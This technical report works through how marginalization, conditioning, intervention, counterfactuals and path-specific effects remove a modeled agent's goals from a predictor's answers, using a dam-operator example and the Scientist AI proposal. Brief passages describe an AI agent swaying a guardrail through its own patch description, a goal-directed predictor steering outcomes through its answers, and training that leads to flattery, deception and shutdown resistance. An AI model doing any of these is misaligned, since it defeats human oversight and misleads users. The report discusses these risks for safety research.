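# Removing modeled agents' influence from a predictor's answers by intervention or marginalization

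## Background: predictors whose models contain agents

A predictor is a system that takes a question and some context and returns a probability, without choosing actions. Examples include river-flood models, epidemic models, and a neural network that estimates how likely a piece of code is to damage the machine that runs it. A query is a question of the form "how probable is y, given context x?", and its answer is usually written Q(y | x).

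Much of what people want to predict depends on what other people do. Whether a town floods may depend on someone operating a dam upstream, and whether a drug appears to work depends partly on which patients the doctors chose to treat. To answer such questions well, a predictor has to model the people, firms or AI systems involved and their goals. These are its modeled agents. Their goals can shape its answers, and users sometimes want an answer without that influence. Three operations might remove it: averaging the answer over what the agents might want or do, setting the agents' choices to a fixed value inside the model, and asking what would have happened if the agents had acted differently. The three can give different answers, and much of the difficulty is in working out which one a user needs.

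### Why the agents are in the model

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as things that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), a conference tutorial, uses a sharper test, which is whether something would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A dam operator who learns that the spillway now drains into a school will probably stop using it, whereas a river runs downhill whatever that does to the town below.

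Any predictor trained on human text must account for agents, because agents wrote the text. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) points out that people write to persuade, entertain or coordinate. A predictor trained directly on their writing therefore learns how people pursue goals through language, as well as facts about the world. The goals themselves rarely appear in the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) classes intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so a predictor can at best infer their probability from what people said and did.

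Leaving agents out of a model does not remove their influence from the data. Flood records from below a dam reflect decades of decisions about the gates, and a model with no variable for the operator will mix the effects of those decisions into what it learns about rain and rivers. An explicit agent variable, which represents an agent's goal, belief, policy or action, at least gives the designer something to average over or set. In this report, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

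Designers have more than one reason to want the agents' goals kept out of a predictor's answers. A manufacturer's safety report reflects both the product and what the manufacturer wants readers to believe, and someone asking about the product wants only the information about the product. A council considering taking over a dam needs to know what releasing water does, and the current operator's habits make that harder to learn.

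In AI safety, the reason is often that the predictor serves as a guardrail. It estimates the harm of a candidate output, and the surrounding system blocks the output if the estimate exceeds a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. A deployment layer compares the patch's predicted consequences with preset safety limits before the patch goes through. If the agent could influence that prediction, for instance through its own description of the patch, the check would be much less useful.

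### Scientist AI

The main AI proposal in which these questions arise is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues put forward in 2025 and which the nonprofit LawZero is now developing. In the 2025 version by Bengio and colleagues it has two parts. A world model proposes causal explanations of the observed data and weights them, favouring those that fit well and are short. An inference machine takes a query and returns a probability, averaging over the competing explanations so that it does not have to bet on one. The 2026 version calls the question-answering part the Predictor and trains it to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating prior beliefs P₀ on a dataset Dₙ by Bayes' rule:

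Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The training text records who claimed what and leaves the truth of each claim to be inferred (a step called contextualization), and the training rules forbid rewarding the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The aim is a system that can forecast planning and deception by others without planning or deceiving anyone itself. Bengio and colleagues specify requirements for contextualization but not a finished algorithm, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with much left to do.

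### Three routes from an agent's goal to an answer

A predictor might have to estimate whether a town below a dam will flood this season. The dam operator's goals can influence the predictor's answer in three ways, which call for different treatment.

*The agent wrote the evidence.* The operator keeps the log of water levels. If a high reading would trigger an expensive order to lower the reservoir, the logged readings may run low. The operator's purposes then affect the predictor's input, even if the predictor understands rivers correctly. Even when a record is slanted, it is true that this source made this claim at this time. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth, which is false even though it is a fact that he wrote it.

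*The agent's action causes the outcome.* The operator opens or shuts the gates, which affects whether there is a flood. No deception is involved. Because the flood depends on what the operator wants, its probability does too, and a predictor that ignored this would be wrong about this season. Removing the operator's influence here changes the question from what will happen to what would happen under some other arrangement.

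*The agent acts in order to change the answer.* Suppose that insurers set premiums from the predictor's output and that the operator pays part of those premiums. The operator might then release water in the weeks when the insurers run their queries and hold it again afterwards, or fill the local press with reassuring articles. The operator still acts through the gates and written evidence, but now does so to change the predictor's answer. This requires the operator to know that the predictor exists and how people use it. Past data also becomes a poor guide because, by the test from Carey and colleagues, such an agent will behave differently once a different predictor, or a different use of the predictor's output, changes what the behaviour achieves.

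### Goals of the predictor itself

All three routes can operate on a predictor that has no goals. A predictor with its own goals is a separate problem. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed. A classifier trained in the standard way to match the data is not, but one whose training artificially counts errors on one class double does have a preference.

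A question-answering system can affect the world because its users act on its answers. If the system had a goal, it would pursue that goal through those answers. Even with a goal that looks harmless, such as maximizing the long-run accuracy of its predictions, it could do well by making the world more predictable. Self-fulfilling forecasts pose a subtler difficulty. When several different answers would each come true once released, even a purely predictive system in effect picks which of them happens. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish honestly predicting what agents do, which they want a system to do, from being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. They call a predictor with no stake in the outcomes "disinterested".

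Both problems arise when a model imitates people. A language model learns to continue text as a person would have, and that person had goals that the prompt may not mention. According to LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), training a system to imitate people and then to win users' approval can lead to anything from flattery to deception and resistance to being shut down. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a model of the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictive model, but can easily become so through later training or the software around it. These positions are compatible because the effect of a prediction depends on how its output is used. For example, the probability that an angry employee's next sentence is a threat is a prediction about the employee, but software that samples a sentence from that distribution and sends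 it may send a threat, as the employee might have.

Operations on a modeled agent therefore give no protection against a predictor's own goal. If a predictor biases its flood forecasts to serve such a goal, averaging over everything the dam operator might do will not correct the bias, because the goal need not correspond to any variable in the model. A predictor with no goal of its own can still give the answer the operator hoped for if it receives the operator's doctored log and has no reason to doubt it.

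### Causal models and what one can do with them

A *causal model* is a set of variables, with a mechanism for each that computes it from its direct causes and random noise. Bengio and colleagues write this as v = f_v(pa_v, η_v), where pa_v is the set of direct causes (the "parents") of v and η_v is the noise. In a standard example, which Carey and colleagues also use, rain affects whether a sprinkler runs, and both affect the grass. By their definition, one event causes another if an outside intervention that changed the first would also change the second.

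*Conditioning* means updating on the observation that a variable has a certain value, which also changes beliefs about that variable's causes. For example, someone who finds the grass wet in the morning has reason to think it rained overnight.

*Marginalization* means averaging an answer over all the values of a variable, weighted by their probability. To estimate how likely the grass is to be wet tomorrow without knowing whether the sprinkler will run, a predictor works out the probability in each case and averages the two. Queries seldom mention every relevant variable, so a predictor has to marginalize constantly. Inferring from wet grass whether it rained, for example, requires summing over every other kind of weather and over whether anyone turned on the sprinkler. Bengio and colleagues note that the exact sum is intractable in a large model, and they propose training a neural network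 to approximate it.

*Intervention*, written do(A = a), means setting a variable to a value in the model and disconnecting it from its usual causes. Turning the sprinkler on by hand wets the grass but is no evidence about the rain. When the variable belongs to an agent, someone has to choose an action, goal or policy to replace the agent's own, called the reference value. Bengio and colleagues also treat the predictor's released answer (the deployed prediction) as an intervention, because releasing it affects the world, whereas updating on a dataset changes only beliefs.

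A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened under a different action, given what was actually observed. Suppose the sprinkler ran last night and the grass is wet. A counterfactual question is whether the grass would be wet if the sprinkler had stayed off. Puddles in the street, which the sprinkler does not reach, would suggest that it rained that night and that the grass would be wet even without the sprinkler.

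Writers on Scientist AI often use "counterfactual" more loosely. Bengio and colleagues apply it to questions about a future event that assume nobody ever sees the predictor's output, and Fornasiere and colleagues apply it to questions about what would follow if the predictor output some value q. In the stricter vocabulary, both are interventions, because neither kind of question has to start from an observed outcome and revise the action that led to it. Fornasiere and colleagues add that answering such questions accurately remains an open problem.

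### The dam in numbers

Carey and colleagues add an agent to the lawn model by letting someone decide when the sprinkler runs. The dam model also has an agent, the operator. Its four variables are the season, the operator's goal, the operator's action and whether the town floods.

A season is wet or dry with probability 0.5 each, and the operator sees which. With probability 0.8 the operator aims to protect the town and releases water exactly when the season is wet. With probability 0.2 the operator aims at profit and always holds the water, because it is worth money. The operator's goal is independent of the season. The town never floods in a dry season. In a wet season it floods with probability 0.6 if the operator holds the water and 0.1 if they release it.

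| Operator's goal | Season | Action | Probability of flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the town | Wet | Release | 0.1 |
| Protect the town | Dry | Hold | 0 |
| Profit | Wet | Hold | 0.6 |
| Profit | Dry | Hold | 0 |

The operator's goal affects flooding only through the operator's action. The season affects flooding both directly and through that action. Shut gates may therefore mean either that the season is dry and flooding is not a concern, or that the season is wet and the operator is pursuing profit.

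Different people would ask this model different questions. A resident wants to know how likely a flood is this season under the current operator, whoever he is. An insurer who has just heard that the gates are shut wants the probability of a flood given that news. An engineer assessing a proposed rule to keep the gates shut in every season needs to know how keeping them shut affects the probability of a flood. After a flood with the gates shut, a court may ask whether the town would have stayed dry if the operator had released the water.

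## Theory: what each operation does to an answer

The resident, the insurer, the engineer and the court can all get their answers from the same dam model. Write S for the season, G for the operator's goal, A for the operator's action and F for a flood. Each variable depends only on its direct causes, so the probability of any complete course of events is a product of four factors:

P(s, g, a, f) = P(s) · P(g) · P(a | s, g) · P(f | s, a)

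The third factor is the operator's policy. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives this factorization for any model with no causal loops and with independent noise terms. He also notes that marginalization and conditioning need only the joint distribution of the variables, which anyone with enough records can estimate, while interventions and counterfactuals need assumptions about what causes what, which do not follow from the records.

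### Marginalization

The resident's question mentions neither the goal nor the gates, so the predictor sums over both, and over the season:

P(f) = Σ P(s) · P(g) · P(a | s, g) · P(f | s, a), summed over s, g and a

Only wet seasons contribute to the probability of a flood. The season is wet and the operator is protecting with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. This operator releases water, and the town then floods with probability 0.1, which contributes 0.04. The season is wet and the operator is profit-seeking with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This operator keeps the gates shut, and the town then floods with probability 0.6, which contributes 0.06. The total probability of a flood is 0.10.

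The operator no longer appears in the answer's wording but still affects the answer. Suppose the share of profit-seekers among operators rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The sum becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.025 + 0.15 = 0.175, although the river and the weather have not changed. For any share q of profit-seekers, the answer is 0.05 + 0.25q. Averaging over the operators' goals weights each goal by its frequency, so the profit motive affects the answer in proportion to how common it is.

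The 0.10 figure is useful to the resident, who is affected by whichever operator the town gets, but it misleads anyone who takes it to describe the river alone.

Redrawing the agent's choice has the same limitation, because it averages over the choices the agent's policy could produce but leaves the policy unchanged. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which traces AI agents' decisions back to individual steps, lists five ways to manipulate a step: redraw its action from the unchanged policy, force an action, force an observation, alter the context, or alter the policy. It relies mainly on redrawing. At the dam, picking a new operator from the same population and letting them choose gives 0.10 again.

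### Conditioning

The insurer conditions on the news that the gates are shut:

P(f | a) = P(f, a) / P(a)

The gates stay shut in every dry season (probability 0.5) and in wet seasons under a profit-seeker (0.1), so P(hold) = 0.6. Shut gates and a flood occur together with probability 0.06, so P(flood | hold) = 0.06 / 0.6 = 0.10. The same calculation for open gates gives P(flood | release) = 0.04 / 0.4 = 0.10.

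The news therefore doesn't change the insurer's estimate of flood risk, even though holding water in a wet season is six times as dangerous as releasing it. The extra danger is offset because the season is less likely to be wet when the gates are shut. The probability is then 0.1 / 0.6, or one in six, whereas the season is certain to be wet when the gates are open, since nobody in this model releases water in a dry one.

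The exact tie is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. If half of all operators are profit-seekers, P(flood | hold) rises to 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20 while P(flood | release) stays at 0.10. So when we condition on an action, the answer still depends on the agents' goals, because those goals determine what can be inferred from the action.

### Intervention on the action

Under the engineer's proposed rule the operator's policy no longer matters, so the engineer deletes that factor from the product and puts the chosen action into the rest:

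P(f | do(a)) = Σ P(s) · P(f | s, a), summed over s

The goal also drops out, because its probabilities sum to one and nothing else in the formula depends on it. Keeping the gates shut gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.30, and keeping them open gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. Pearl calls the shortened product the truncated factorization.

So holding water in every season is six times as risky as releasing it in every season, although the records show no association between the gates and floods. The two formulas differ only in how they weight the seasons. Conditioning uses P(s | a), the probability of each season given what the operator did, while intervention uses P(s), the probability of each season regardless of what the operator does. The interventional formula doesn't include the share of profit-seekers, so its answer stays at 0.30 for holding and 0.05 for releasing if that share changes.

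The gap between the two operations can be large in practice. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained a simple AI agent to collect a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze. In its training mazes, the floor was always sand when the reward was on the left and grass when it was on the right. In mazes of that kind, the agent went left with probability 0.996 when the reward was on the left. When the experimenters moved the reward without changing the floor, the corresponding interventional probability was 0.536, because the agent had learned to follow the floor. A second agent, trained on all four combinations of floor and reward, scored 0.996 on both measures. The experimenters set a feature of the agent's surroundings instead of its action, but the calculation has the same form, with the floor in place of the season.

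### Intervention on the goal

A council might prefer to keep an operator at the dam and ask what would happen if that person aimed to protect the town. This intervention sets G and deletes P(g), but keeps the factor that turns a goal and a season into an action:

P(f | do(g)) = Σ P(s) · P(a | s, g) · P(f | s, a), summed over s and a

With the goal set to protection, the operator releases in a wet season and holds in a dry one, so the answer is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. With the goal set to profit, the operator holds in both, so the answer is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.30.

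These results match those for do(release) and do(hold), but the interventions are different. Setting the goal to protection replaces the operator's policy with "release exactly when the season is wet", so the operator still responds to the weather. Setting the action to release opens the gates in dry seasons too. The answers agree only because dry-season releases are harmless in the model. If a dry-season release flooded the town with probability 0.02, do(release) would give 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06, and do(protect) would still give 0.05.

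Operators now release water in 40% of seasons. If a machine opened the gates in a random 40% of seasons, the probability of a flood would be 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20, twice the present figure, because the releases would no longer depend on the rain. Someone who wants to remove an agent's influence may want to remove only the agent's motives, or also the agent's skill at responding to events. An intervention on the action removes both.

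The causal literature draws a similar distinction between hard interventions, which cut a variable off from all its usual causes, and soft ones, which change how the variable responds to them. With respect to the gates, do(release) is hard and do(protect) is soft. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) notes that causal claims depend on which kind of intervention a person means. A claim that a predictor has "intervened on the agent" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the variable and its reference value.

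Conditioning and intervening give the same answer for the goal, though not for the action. Learning that the operator wants to protect the town also gives 0.05, because nothing else in this model causes the goal, so it provides no information about the season. If profit-seeking companies tended to buy dams on wetter rivers, the two answers would differ. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) similarly observes that, for a predictor's own reports, the distinction between conditioning and intervening matters only if the predictor models the process that generates them.

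### Counterfactuals: Pearl's three steps

Suppose the town has flooded, and someone asks whether it would have flooded if the operator had released the water. The interventional answer, 0.05, is wrong for this question because it doesn't account for the flood.

To take the flood into account, the dam model needs more detail. It gives the probability of a flood in a wet season, 0.6 with the gates shut and 0.1 with them open, but not what determines whether the town floods in a particular season. Let U, a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, stand for everything else that matters, such as how closely the storms follow one another. In a wet season, the town floods if U is below 0.6 with the gates shut, or below 0.1 with them open. U is the same whichever way the gates are set. Pearl's procedure then has three steps.

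*Abduction* infers the hidden facts from what happened. A flood means the season was wet. Shut gates account for 0.06 of the total flood probability of 0.10 and open gates for 0.04, so the gates were shut with probability 0.6 and open with probability 0.4. U lies below 0.6 if the gates were shut and below 0.1 if they were open.

*Action* changes the model. The operator's policy goes out, and A = release takes its place.

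*Prediction* recomputes the outcome using the inferred hidden facts. If the gates were open anyway, the town still floods. If they were shut, the town floods with open gates only if U is below 0.1. Given that U is below 0.6, the probability of this is 0.1 / 0.6 = 1/6. The answer is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.50.

In symbols this is P(F_release | F) = 0.50, where F_release means a flood in the model with the gates set open. The court also knows that the gates were shut, so it can drop the case where they were open. That leaves a probability of one in six that the town would have flooded anyway and five in six that it would have stayed dry. Pearl calls the second figure the probability of necessity. It meets the legal standard he cites, under which a plaintiff should win if it is "more probable than not" that the damage would not have occurred without the defendant's action.

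*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that the same three steps also cover the earlier operations. Skipping the action step gives conditioning, and skipping the abduction step gives intervention.

### What the counterfactual answer assumes

The figure of 0.50 depends on the assumption that one U decides the outcome for both settings of the gates. Other assumptions fit the same flood probabilities. The outcomes with open and shut gates might depend on separate random draws, as they would if open gates exposed the town to a different kind of accident. The wet seasons that flood with open gates could even be exactly those that would have stayed dry with shut gates, though this would be odd for a dam.

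| What decides a flood in a wet season | Chance of a flood after release, given any flood | Same, given a flood behind shut gates |
|---|---|---|
| One U shared by both gate settings | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Separate, independent draws | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Floods with open gates only where shut gates would have kept the town dry | 0.40 | 0 |

In the second row, for example, a flood with the gates shut gives no information about the draw for open gates, so the answer is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. All three models agree on every marginal, conditional and interventional result above. Even an experiment that set the gates at random for a thousand years could not distinguish them, because nobody can observe the same season with the gates both open and shut. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) makes the same point about drug trials, which cannot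 go back and observe treated patients without the drug. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also warns that counterfactual answers depend strongly on how the model introduces its noise variables.

This uncertainty is harmless for the court because the probability that release would have kept the town dry is 5/6, 0.9 or 1 in the three models, and at least 5/6 in every other model consistent with the flood probabilities. When a counterfactual answer matters, such a range is worth computing before arguing about the noise.

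An assumption can also fix the number. Suppose that holding water never prevents a flood, so that any season that floods with open gates would also flood with shut ones. The shared U has this property, which Pearl calls monotonicity. He gives a formula for the probability of necessity in that case, which for the dam reads:

[P(f | hold) − P(f | release)] / P(f | hold) + [P(f | release) − P(f | do(release))] / P(hold, f)

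The first term uses only the association in the records and is zero here. The second term corrects for the operators' habit of releasing water in wet conditions. It equals (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.06 = 0.83, the same five in six. A court that looked only at how often floods followed each gate setting would have found no case against the operator.

Counterfactuals about an agent's own behaviour raise the same issue. Déletang and colleagues observed an unknown agent collecting a red reward in one of two rooms, and asked what it would have collected if the gate to the other room had been open. Given a population of agents that preferred either red or green, they inferred a probability of 0.996 that this one preferred red and 0.992 that it would have collected red in the other room. The second probability follows if the agent's preference carries over to the imagined case and its rare slips are drawn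 again (0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004), which corresponds to separate draws in the dam model. They add that such questions make sense only with prior knowledge of a population the agent might have come from.

"If the operator had released the water" can also be read as a backtracking counterfactual. Pearl's procedure keeps the background facts and changes the operator's mechanism, while *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) examines keeping the mechanisms and changing the background facts. In the dam model, operators release water only if the season is wet and they want to protect the town, so the backtracking reading is "if the season had been wet and the operator had been protective". After a season with shut gates and no flood, Pearl's procedure with the shared U gives a flood probability of 0 under release. The backtracking reading gives about 0.09 if U stays the same, because a season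 that was almost certainly dry must become wet. Backtracking is a poor way to remove an agent's influence because it again makes the action evidence of the goal and the season.

### Path-specific effects

So far the operator's goal has affected floods only through the gates. Suppose the operator also maintains the town's flood wall, which protectors repair and profit-seekers neglect. With a sound wall, the probabilities of a flood in a wet season stay at 0.1 with the gates open and 0.6 with them shut. With a neglected wall, they are 0.3 and 0.9.

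A regulator may want to know the flood risk if the profit motive no longer affected the gates but still affected the wall. Setting the goal to protection would change both, and fixing the gates open would stop them from responding to the weather. A *path-specific effect* instead uses different values of the goal along different causal routes. W denotes the wall, and F(A(g), W(g′)) denotes the flood that would result if the gates were as they would be under goal g and the wall as it would be under goal g′.

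| Gates as under | Wall as under | Probability of flooding |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Protection | 0.05 |
| Profit | Protection | 0.30 |
| Protection | Profit | 0.15 |
| Profit | Profit | 0.45 |

With the original mix of operators, the overall risk is now 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.13. Removing only the goal's influence through the gates lowers it to 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. The remaining 0.02 above 0.05 comes from the neglected wall.

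Compared with a protective operator, a profit-motivated one adds 0.25 to the risk through the gates alone, 0.10 through the wall alone, and 0.40 through both. The combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects, 0.35, because neglecting the wall adds more risk when the gates are shut. The amount of risk attributed to the gates therefore depends on the state of the wall in the comparison.

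Pearl motivates such questions with employment discrimination, where a court must decide whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race or sex had been different and everything else the same. He also mentions controlling how messages are routed in a network of interacting agents. Carey and colleagues apply the idea to software that screens job applications. They label some causal paths from gender to the prediction fair and others unfair.

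The notation mixes two imagined worlds, one for each goal, but there is often a version that can be carried out in practice. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) expands the causal graph so that path-specific effects become ordinary interventions. In the dam example, this means having one person who wants to protect the town run the gates and another who wants profit look after the wall.

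The routes cannot be separated when both first pass through the same variable. Suppose the operator's goal determines a staffing budget, which affects both the gates and the wall. The regulator's question now requires the budget to be generous when it affects the gates and meagre when it affects the wall, in the same season. The literature calls such a variable a recanting witness because it needs two conflicting values, like a witness who changes their testimony. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) reports a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl for graphs without hidden variables: the data determine a path-specific effect if and only if the route has no recanting witness.

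*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) analyzes a case with four routes from a cause to an outcome, two of which begin at the same intermediate variable. The separate effects of those two generally can't be determined from data, but the effects of the other two can be under standard assumptions. Modeled agents probably produce this situation often. A person's plan comes from their goals and guides most of what they do, so it lies on nearly every route a designer might want to separate.

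### Actions that nobody takes

Suppose the dam has an emergency tunnel that no operator ever opens. Then P(flood | tunnel) = P(flood, tunnel) / P(tunnel) is zero divided by zero, so conditioning gives no answer. P(flood | do(tunnel)) still has a value in a full causal model, because the mechanism for flooding produces an outcome for every possible setting, including those no operator would choose.

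A quantity can have a value in the model even if data cannot determine it. Pearl calls a quantity identifiable, under a set of assumptions, if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and give the same distribution of the data also give the same value for the quantity. If no record shows the tunnel in use, two models can match every record and still give completely different predictions of what opening the tunnel would do.

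The original dam model has a less obvious gap of the same kind. Nobody releases water in a dry season, so the records don't cover that case. The model's answer of 0.05 for do(release) assumes that a dry season never brings a flood, whatever the gates do. If a dry-season release flooded the town with probability r, do(release) would be 0.05 + 0.5r, anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55, and the records would look the same. A Bayesian predictor that considered every value of r equally likely would answer 0.30, the same as for do(hold), so it would give the engineer no reason to prefer open gates. Its answer for do(release) would also come largely from its prior.

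Statisticians guard against this with a positivity assumption. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) states it as 0 < P(A = a | X = x) < 1, meaning that each action occurs sometimes, but not always, in every kind of circumstance x. Purposeful agents tend to violate it, because the more reliably an operator avoids a foolish action, the less we can learn about it from the records. Intervening on the goal can be safer. For example, the answer for do(protect) uses only wet seasons with release and dry seasons with holding, both of which occur in the records.

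Experiments can fill such gaps. Déletang and colleagues ran their agents in a simulator, where an analyst can force an event that would never occur by itself, such as a lava tile appearing beside the agent, and see what follows. In another test, a red agent and a blue agent moved left or right together, one leading and the other usually copying it. The probability that the blue agent was the leader stayed at 0.5 under observation, but rose to 0.823 when the analyst pushed the red agent left and the blue one went right.

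*Certifying Interventional Agreement* cites a 2022 result by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data alone leave interventional and counterfactual quantities undetermined. Scientist AI faces the same limit, since its Predictor weighs many causal models at once. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some of these models are indistinguishable, such as one in which an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds and one with the causation reversed.

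The table collects the results. It uses the original dam model except in the last row, which adds the flood wall.

| Operation | Formula | Result | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalization | P(f) | 0.10 | Any mention of the operator | The operators' goals, as weights, and their policies |
| Conditioning on the action | P(f \| a) | Hold 0.10, release 0.10 | Uncertainty about the action | The operators' goals, and the action as evidence about the season |
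| Intervention on the action | P(f \| do(a)) | Hold 0.30, release 0.05 | The goal, the policy and the response to the season | The effect of the chosen action |
| Intervention on the goal | P(f \| do(g)) | Protect 0.05, profit 0.30 | The existing mix of goals | The response to the season under the chosen goal |
| Counterfactual | P(F_release \| F) | 0.50 with one shared U, 0.40 to 0.50 in general | The operator's choice in the season that flooded | What the flood reveals about the season, the gates and chance |
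| Path-specific, gates only | P(F(A(protect), W(G))) | 0.07, compared with 0.13 before | The goal's influence through the gates | The goal's influence through the wall |

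## Theory: agents as sources of the evidence

The calculations so far took the predictor's evidence at face value. But when the operator writes that evidence in the log, the operator's goal affects both what happens at the gates and how much to trust the evidence. A predictor that disregards the goal when predicting the gates may therefore still need it to interpret the log.

### The report of a dry season

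Suppose the operator publishes a report on the season before anyone else can check the river. A protective operator reports truthfully, but a profit-seeker always reports "dry", because a "wet" report would bring an order to lower the reservoir. As before, half of all seasons are wet and one operator in five seeks profit.

This year's report says the season is dry. Either the season really is dry, which has probability 0.5 and makes both kinds of operator write "dry", or it is wet and a profit-seeker wrote the report, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A "dry" report therefore has probability 0.6, and

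P(wet | "dry") = 0.1 / 0.6 = 1/6

In that wet case the operator is a profit-seeker, who keeps the gates shut, so the probability of a flood is 1/6 × 0.6 = 0.10. The insurer got the same figures when it learned that the gates were shut, because in this model operators write "dry" in exactly the seasons when they keep the gates shut.

Now suppose the predictor assumes that the operator is protective. A protective operator writes "dry" only in dry seasons, so the probabilities of a wet season and a flood both fall to 0. Setting the operator's goal to protection everywhere in the model has the same effect. It changes how the modeled operator will run the gates, but it also makes the predictor treat the existing report as honest. The predictor then becomes certain that the town is safe, even though the real operator may have lied.

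Averaging over the operator's goals avoids this if the predictor uses the right weights. A "dry" report from a protective operator rules out a wet season, while one from a profit-seeker leaves the probability of a wet season at 0.5. Weighting these probabilities by the original shares of operators gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, which is too low because the report is also evidence about the operator's goals. It raises the probability that the operator is a profit-seeker from 0.2 to 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3, so the correct probability of a wet season is 1/3 × 0.5 = 1/6.

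A simpler predictor might leave out the goal and assume that 20% of wet seasons are misreported. It would also put the probability of a wet season at 1/6. But with nothing to connect the report to the gates, it would use the average flood risk in a wet season, 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20, and put the probability of a flood at 1/6 × 0.20 = 0.033, a third of the right answer. This estimate is too low because the operators who misreport wet seasons also keep the gates shut in them, and only a model with a variable for the goal can represent this.

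### Reading the past and setting the future

Suppose the council takes over the dam just after the report comes out. Its staff will watch the river and release water exactly when the season is wet. The council wants to know today's flood risk under that policy, and the departing operator's report is its only information about the season.

This query needs the real uncertainty about the operator's goal when it interprets the report, and a fixed policy when it predicts what happens at the gates. Write r for the report and π for the council's policy:

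P(f | r, do(π)) = Σ P(s | r) · P(f | s, π(s)), summed over s

The operator's goal affects the answer only through P(s | r), which is proportional to P(s) · Σ_g P(g) · P(r | s, g). The season is wet with probability 1/6. If it is wet, the council releases water and the town floods with probability 0.1. The answer is therefore 1/6 × 0.1, or about 0.017.

| Treatment of the "dry" report | Probability of a wet season | Flood risk under the current operator | Flood risk under the council's policy |
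|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Assume a protective author | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weigh both possible goals | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.017 |

The council should trust the report only partly, since even a report from a doubtful source lowers the council's estimate from 0.05 to 0.017. That estimate depends on how common profit-seekers are. If half of all operators sought profit, it would double to 0.033, because a "dry" report would then be weaker evidence. So the query removes the goal's influence on the gates and keeps its influence on how the predictor interprets the evidence.

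Separating the two is easy here because the report comes before the change of policy. Bengio and colleagues impose a similar order on the Predictor's own released answers, so that intervening on an answer may change the probabilities of future events but not of past ones. An AI agent's description of its own software patch calls for the same treatment. A guardrail can estimate what the patch would do if a careful engineer were using it, but it has to interpret the description as written by an agent that may want approval.

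### Contextualization step by step

Scientist AI is meant to apply this kind of reasoning to all the text it learns from. Contextualization first sorts every record into two kinds. A *factual observation* is a directly measured value, the output of a program that someone ran, or a proven statement. Anything else becomes a *communication act*, a record of what a named source said, where and when. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives Zagreb's average temperature in 2024 as an example of a factual statement, and a forecast of at least 1.5°C of global warming by 2035 as an example of a communication act. "Hello!" is also a communication act, even though it makes no claim.

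The dataset would therefore record the operator's report as something like "the operator of the dam wrote on 1 March that the season is dry", a statement that is true even if the season is wet.

Whether the claim is true becomes a latent variable, which nobody has observed and the Predictor has to infer. The variable's name, "the season is dry", uses the same wording as a verified fact.

During training, a companion model called the Explainer proposes latent statements that could account for a record, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. When the record is a communication act asserting x, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include "x is true" among its proposals. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described this as forcing the model to commit at every step on whether what the person said was true. The Explainer may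 also propose other causes, such as the author's intentions, but doesn't have to. In the dam example, it would have to propose a statement about the season but could leave out the operator's goal. If it never proposed a goal, the Predictor could get the season right and still understate the flood risk by a factor of three, judging by the error-rate calculation above.

The trained Predictor's answer depends on whether a query asks about the season or about the operator's report. Before any report comes out, "the season is wet" has probability 0.5, while "the operator will report a wet season" has probability 0.4. A model that had only learned to continue the operator's log would answer 0.4 even to someone who wanted the probability that the season is wet.

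Recording the source also protects a predictor from being misled by repetition. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. They argue that an ordinary language model would come to repeat the claim, whereas a contextualized one would mainly learn about the people making it. In the dam model, the operator might plant ten articles saying the season is dry. The predictor's probability of a wet season stays at 1/6 if it knows the articles share an author, but falls to about one in ten million if it mistakes them for the reports of ten independent operators.

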